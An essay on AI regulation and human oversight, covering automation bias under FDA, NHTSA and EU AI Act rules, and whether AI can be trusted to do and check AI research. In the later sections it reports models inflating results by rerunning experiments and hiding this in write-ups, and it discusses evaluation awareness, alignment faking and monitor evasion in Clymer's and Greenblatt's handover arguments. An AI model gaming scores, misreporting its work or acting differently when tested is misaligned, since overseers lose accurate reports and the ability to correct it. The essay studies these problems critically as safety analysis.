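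Lawyers describe the FDA's new position on automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions as factors in whether software merely supports a doctor. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that software for urgent decisions remains a regulated device, and that the FDA still warns about automation bias when it explains why doctors need to review recommendations independently. Both accounts could be right if the FDA dropped these factors from one condition of the exemption and kept them in another. A company that makes software for urgent decisions should ask the FDA before assuming the software is exempt.

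The larger problem is that the exemption depends on whether doctors *can* review the advice, and nobody has to show that they do. The doctors in the Pakistani trial were free to reject ChatGPT's advice, but the planted errors still misled them.

### Cars in the United States

US carmakers themselves certify, before selling a car, that it meets federal standards for things like brakes and airbags. NHTSA can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and press for recalls. No federal standard sets how attentive a driver-assistance system must keep its driver, or how safely a driverless car must drive overall.

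Before Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015, it could have tested whether drivers noticed the system's failures, but no federal rule required it to. Tesla did not recall Autopilot over weak controls on driver attention until December 2023. The lack of a testing requirement lets new technology onto the road quickly, but the evidence of a problem may be crashes.

California requires a company to make its case for a permit before its driverless cars carry passengers. Each permit covers particular conditions, so the state could stop Waymo's freeway driving without stopping its city rides. The permits don't apply to systems like Autopilot, where a person is legally the driver. As a result, California examines the software more closely when nobody has to supervise it than when an ordinary customer does, even though customers may supervise badly.

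Permits can also delay a safer system. If Waymo's own figures are right, a delay would lead to about three extra injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of its cars. That is a good argument for letting Waymo expand on city streets, the only roads its figures cover.

### The EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. AI in aviation falls mainly under aviation law. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

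| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Most other rules, including many on transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy and human oversight for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) |
| Accuracy and human oversight for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed from August 2027) |

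The rule on staff now requires organisations to take measures to support "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer could comply by running a course without checking whether anyone learned to spot the system's errors.

#### Articles 14 and 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. It sets no minimum figure, but developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. A buyer can compare the declared figure with the results of its own trial, though the figure doesn't cover the decisions people make with the system.

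Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them remember that people tend to follow the output automatically or too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. This definition is broader than the psychologists' because it includes relying automatically on advice that happens to be right.

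Awareness is a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out that the duty falls on the developer, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and tiredness. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that organisation to assign competent, trained supervisors with the authority and support they need, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these duties should include dealing with automation bias.

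Enforcing that would be difficult because one bad decision can't show that a supervisor relied too much on the AI. People also make mistakes without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the records, for instance to see whether someone approved decisions too quickly. Organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which should help.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold a developer might use for unfairness. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a manager who leaves the list alone may be over-relying on the system or may have good reasons to think it fair.

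#### Who checks, and what happens to existing systems

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves, without an outside body. Biometric systems may need an outside assessment, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure for that product. A substantial change requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the developer specified them in the first assessment. This rule resembles the FDA's update plans.

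Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission. In the US, by contrast, medical software can be exempt from regulation partly because a doctor is able to review its advice. The experiments on wrong advice better support the EU approach. But that approach also has a gap, because developers can decide for themselves that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks work that a person has already finished. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias may give such a system more influence than its developer intended.

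EU lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on how developers manage quality. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay leaves people who are wrongly rejected by a hiring system without these protections for another 16 months.

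Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply from the start. The exemption avoids disrupting products that people already use, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and delay major improvements.

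### Does required oversight have to work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then create a false sense of security, and agencies can adopt faulty systems and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency adopts it.

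Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, made a similar criticism of the draft AI Act. They pointed out that a human supervisor may override a good output as well as accept a bad one, so human supervision doesn't by itself make good decisions more likely.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether supervisors have had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have supervisors monitor the system for a while and count how many bad outputs the supervisors detect and correct. A checklist is easy to use, but a useless arrangement can pass it. For example, Uber's test car had a working brake pedal and a trained operator, but the operator was looking away.

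#### The case for oversight without proof

One reply to Green is that oversight assigns responsibility even if supervisors miss many errors. A named person has a reason to pay attention and the authority to stop the system, and someone harmed by a decision knows whom to ask to reconsider it. But responsibility can also fall on the person with the least control. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber, which had designed the job and switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. It is fairer to also hold responsible the managers who set the workload and choose the safeguards.

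One objection to requiring strict proof is that it could delay useful systems. Langer and colleagues note that good experiments need specialists, results from one workplace may not apply in another, and somebody has to decide how often to repeat the experiments. Small firms would find this hardest. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing every oversight arrangement might be the best approach, but because of the cost, they doubt lawmakers will require it for all high-risk systems.

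Some kinds of proof can be gathered quickly. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors catch more than 90% of a certain kind of error, an organisation can plant 29 such errors and check that supervisors catch them all, or plant 61 and check that they catch at least 59. Many offices could do that in a few weeks of ordinary work. Showing that a whole system reduces rare, serious harms may take years, so regulators should set separate timetables for the two kinds of proof.

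Banning a system would do harm if final decisions are much better with it than they were before, even if supervisors catch only half of its errors. Regulators could accept checklists for minor uses and require tests with planted errors where mistakes are serious. They could also approve a system for use with full checking, then demand evidence before an organisation checks less. Langer and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which an unclear checklist result leads to an experiment.

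### What a regulator can demand and what only the user can test

A regulator can require the developer to provide evidence about anything that is much the same for every buyer. Evidence about results that depend on the particular workplace has to come from the organisation using the system.

| Evidence a regulator can demand from the developer | Tests that only the user organisation can run |
|---|---|
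| Failure rates for a stated use, with the upper confidence bounds | A silent trial on its own cases |
| Tests for severe failures, including misuse of permissions | Tests with the permissions and safeguards it has actually set up |
| A study of typical users with the AI, including cases where it is wrong | Planted errors under its own workload |
| Results for each new version, and notice before it arrives | Checks on what its own staff can do unaided, and rehearsed outages |

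The developer can't do the work in the right-hand column, because it doesn't know how many cases each supervisor will have or how tired they will be. The regulator can't do it either, but it can require the organisation to run the tests and keep the results, as aviation regulators do when they make airlines check their pilots. The AI Act already requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems according to the developer's instructions. Those instructions could include how to plant errors and what detection rate the developer assumed. An inspector could then compare that rate with the organisation's results.

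## Judging whether AI can be relied on to do and check AI research

AI companies don't need a permit like Waymo's before they let their models help build the next ones. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and developers increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too. If a model gets a program's purpose wrong, its test may repeat the error, and the faulty program will pass. Knight and Leveson found that even programs written by different people fail on the same inputs, and two copies of one model probably share more mistakes than two people do.

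Research is harder to check than code. Suppose a model generates a report that a new training method makes AI systems more honest. A reviewer can rerun the program, but also has to judge whether the test really measured honesty and whether the report omits experiments that went badly. People often disagree about these judgments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

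Anthropic ran into the same problem when it asked AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. At first, other researchers agreed with their verdicts only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss their scores, and kept the verdicts the raters were confident in. It estimates that researchers agree with 77% of the 92 verdicts in the finished benchmark. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 70%, so the model may have been little better than chance at picking the better proposal.

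### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, much as a learner driver keeps to the speed limit while the examiner is in the car. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Details such as an invented company or a password left conveniently in view can give the test away.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and does no harm in those. In 1,000 tests, it would do harm about twice instead of 20 times. The testers would calculate an upper confidence bound of 0.63% on the rate of harm, less than a third of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would move that bound closer to 0.2%, and so further from the true rate.

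A test can also make a model's behavior look worse than it would be in real use. A model might delete an obviously fictional database that it would have left alone in a real company.

Testers can copy tasks from real work, tell the model in half the runs that it is being tested, and compare the results. If its behaviour changes, their other tests may mislead them, but even if it doesn't, the model may still be responding to clues they haven't thought of. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be graded, partly because it is becoming infeasible to hide this from capable models. That is reasonable for measuring how well an agent can do research, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves when nobody is grading it.

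### Clymer's conditions for handing over

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer asks when a developer could stop relying on people to keep its AI research safe. He considers the handover complete once AI agents do most of the software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Clymer imagines agents that finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Reviewing one day's tasks at a minute each would take a researcher 167 hours, so in practice they would just press "approve".

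Clymer compares handing over with keeping people in charge, and does not ask for safety in any absolute sense. People also leak secrets and make mistakes. He thinks handing over is the safer choice if the agents meet two conditions:

- They are more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires.
- They are more trustworthy than those people, which means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the work is done.

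Clymer expects the capability condition to be fairly straightforward to check. Researchers would work with the agents for several months and see whose judgement proved better. They could also leave a year or two of AI research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the main results faster than people did.

The trust condition is harder. Clymer thinks agents will probably be safe in the real work if they behave more safely than people in tests, the tests resemble that work, and the agents are not behaving well in tests to hide other aims. But the real work might amount to years of human research, and no practical test resembles that. Clymer proposes testing the agents thoroughly enough for the start of the work, then having them test one another on harder and harder tasks as they go. If they keep themselves safe at each step as well as people would have, they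 should do so throughout.

Small errors could add up over such a chain. If each of 100 steps had a 1% chance of introducing a fault that nobody corrected, the chance of no such fault in any of them would be 37%. Clymer replies that errors need not accumulate, because agents that are still mostly sound would notice and repair them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this would happen. His argument also requires that the agents don't all go wrong together, and if they are copies of one model, a bad idea that one of them accepts may be accepted by all.

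Clymer regards ruling out faking as the main problem that people still have to solve, and commenters on the essay focused on it. One pointed out that a developer who detects faking and trains the model to stop can't tell whether the faking has gone or the model has learned to hide it. Clymer suggested keeping a second detection method out of training and using it to check the result. This is better than having one method, but if the developer keeps trying new models until one passes, that model may have passed only by luck or because it is better at hiding its faking.

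Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, objected that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones will train a model to produce whatever persuades them. Clymer replied that developers could instead train agents to revise their opinions as sensible people do when new evidence arrives, and then let them think for far longer than people could. People can judge whether agents do this over a few weeks of work, but they would have to trust that the agents still do it after the equivalent of ten years.

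Another commenter noted that an agent can mean well and still do badly at something new, as a kind and honest musician might if put in charge of a country's economy.

### Greenblatt's conditions

Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is mainly about this last problem. Greenblatt wants AI that is not faking, matches leading human experts in safety research and strategic judgement, and tries as hard on work nobody can check as on work people can. It need not be perfect, because if the first systems people defer to are good enough to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, the improvement could sustain itself. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but not that it would be easy.

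He proposes several kinds of test:

- Have the AI do research in a field that people already understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data.
- Ask it to reproduce or improve on research that nobody has published.
- Give it easy opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them.
- Vary how carefully people check its work during training, and see how much this affects the quality of work they could not have checked.

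Varying how long graders spend on answers during training can help test whether a model will do good work on questions that take too long to check fully. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, one with graders who spend ten minutes on each answer and one with graders who spend a day. Experts then spend a week on each version's answers to new questions. If the first version's answers are much worse, it has learned to satisfy hurried graders, and the second may do the same on questions that would take a year to check. If the two are equally good, the developer has some reason to hope that quality doesn't depend on what the graders could see.

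A developer could also test the AI with a long rehearsal. An AI that worked 50 times as fast as a person would do about two years of work in two weeks. But if the work was difficult and conceptual rather than empirical, people might need many months or even years to judge it. Greenblatt considers this the main difficulty with testing, and doesn't expect the tests to provide high assurance.

The weakest step in Greenblatt's argument is an earlier assumption that developers have separately ruled out faking and anything else that would make the tests very misleading, including the AI behaving differently because it knows it is being tested. He acknowledges that avoiding deliberate faking is a large part of the difficulty. His tests would therefore be informative only after someone had solved this problem, which Clymer also left open.

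Greenblatt considers the common objection that safety researchers disagree so strongly with one another that an AI matching their judgement may not be good enough. He replies that experiments would settle many of these disagreements, that poor judgement might make the work perhaps five times slower without ruining it, and that human researchers would face the same problem. The last point is a fair response to anyone who would rather leave the work to people, but it doesn't address the view that neither people nor AI are ready to build such systems. Greenblatt accepts that the risk could be high whether people or AI do the work.

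### Tests of how well AI does research

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a small version of the rediscovery test that Clymer had suggested (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a way of improving a trained model. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no access to the internet. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method that people had devised and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

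GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Somebody relying on the write-ups would have thought both methods worked.

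The test used a single human invention, so the percentages could be quite different for a different one. Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after some disappointing experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a test close to Greenblatt's, using unpublished research. They took the main questions from two papers that human researchers had not yet made public, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS. One got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

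The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, some like those of the human researchers, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

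Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The two studies used different models and different kinds of task, with Epoch AI's agents trying to achieve a high score. A laboratory therefore can't assume that an agent will report honestly on one kind of project because it did so on another.

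The study also tested AI as a checker. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper criticised the drafts through about 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Because both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether the reviewer has good judgement or would reject any paper.

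Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two of the researchers, acknowledges that the two are known for a particular position in the debate over how fast AI will advance. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

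#### A test that AI passed

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, and its result looks very different. On eight research tasks, the model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

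The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but perhaps not by much. The pace of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

| | What people decided in advance | What was left to the AI | Result |
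|---|---|---|---|
| Sherburn | The problem and how to score it | Choosing experiments and interpreting them | Better than the experts |
| Owen and Bye | The goal and how to score it | Inventing and building a method | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The question | Everything else, including what would count as an answer | Two rejections |

The models did worse as people decided less for them. This fits the idea that AI is good at research when somebody has defined success, and poor at deciding what counts as success. But Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests, so progress between models may explain part of the difference. Running all three tests on the same model would settle this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) suggests that progress is not the whole explanation. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's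 own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

An AI that was good enough at research would still have to be trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in all situations. Misalignment means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Anthropic bases this conclusion on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It considers the four arguments stronger together than any one alone. It also expects that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in ways Anthropic knows about, or only in certain situations.

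These arguments may share a weakness. Suppose a badly misaligned model had a 20% chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks failed independently, it would get past all four about 1 time in 600, but if one ability, such as recognising tests (evaluation awareness), defeated all of them, it would do so 1 time in 5. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

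In October 2026, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning, but they did not test the models themselves for the review.

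This kind of reassurance can't support a handover. A model that is safe because it is too weak to do great harm is probably also too weak to take over the research. As models improve and the evidence that they can do the work gets stronger, this reason for thinking them safe gets weaker. The safety margin may already be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

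### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

A company can do research much faster by taking people out of the process. Suppose a research project takes people 80 days to carry out and 20 days to check. If AI does the work a hundred times faster and people still check it, the project takes just under 21 days. Without the human check, it takes less than one day. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a reason to remove people.

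Greenblatt thinks refusing to rely on AI will become steadily less practical, because a careful developer that waits may be overtaken by a careless one and may then lack the AI it needs to protect against other people's systems. If there is no time, he thinks the best choice is probably to hand over to AI that is only just capable enough, since weaker systems are less likely to be faking. With perhaps a month's lead over rivals, he puts the chance that such AI would then manage the risks at over 90%. That estimate assumes the handover starts well, which the other side doubts. He also calls a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

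The commenter who asked how Clymer could tell models that had stopped scheming from models that had got better at hiding it thought that a developer who catches a model scheming should stop, because further training would probably teach it to scheme more skilfully. Yudkowsky's objection leads to a similar conclusion, since an AI's assurances can't make up for people's inability to judge them.

Less is lost by waiting if AI still can't do some essential part of the work. If AI did half of a laboratory's research a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their usual speed, the research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology argues that judgement may be such a bottleneck. That was reasonable given the evidence from July, but TasteVal suggests that at least one part of AI's judgement has improved quickly.

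The two sides disagree mostly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose handing over today carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and six more months of testing would cut that to 4%. Waiting would be safer unless the delay added more than six percentage points of risk from less careful rivals. A company that profits from going first has a motive to overestimate the danger from its rivals and underestimate the danger from itself, so somebody without that motive should check both figures. If each rival hurries because it expects the others to, an agreement to slow down could make all of them safer, provided each could check that the others were keeping to it.

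A laboratory can hand research over to AI one task at a time, an approach Greenblatt discusses. It could rely on AI now to make a program run faster, because people can time the program and compare its output with the old version's. Researchers should keep deciding which questions to study and whether the evidence answers them, until AI does much better on tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues.

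Before relying on an AI reviewer, the laboratory could test it on a mix of sound studies and studies with planted flaws. The flaws should include omitted experiments, since the models in Epoch AI's test left experiments out of their write-ups. Researchers should also keep reviewing some studies without AI, so that they don't become as weak at finding errors as the engineers who used AI in Anthropic's trial. They would need the skill to find errors if they had to take the work back from AI.
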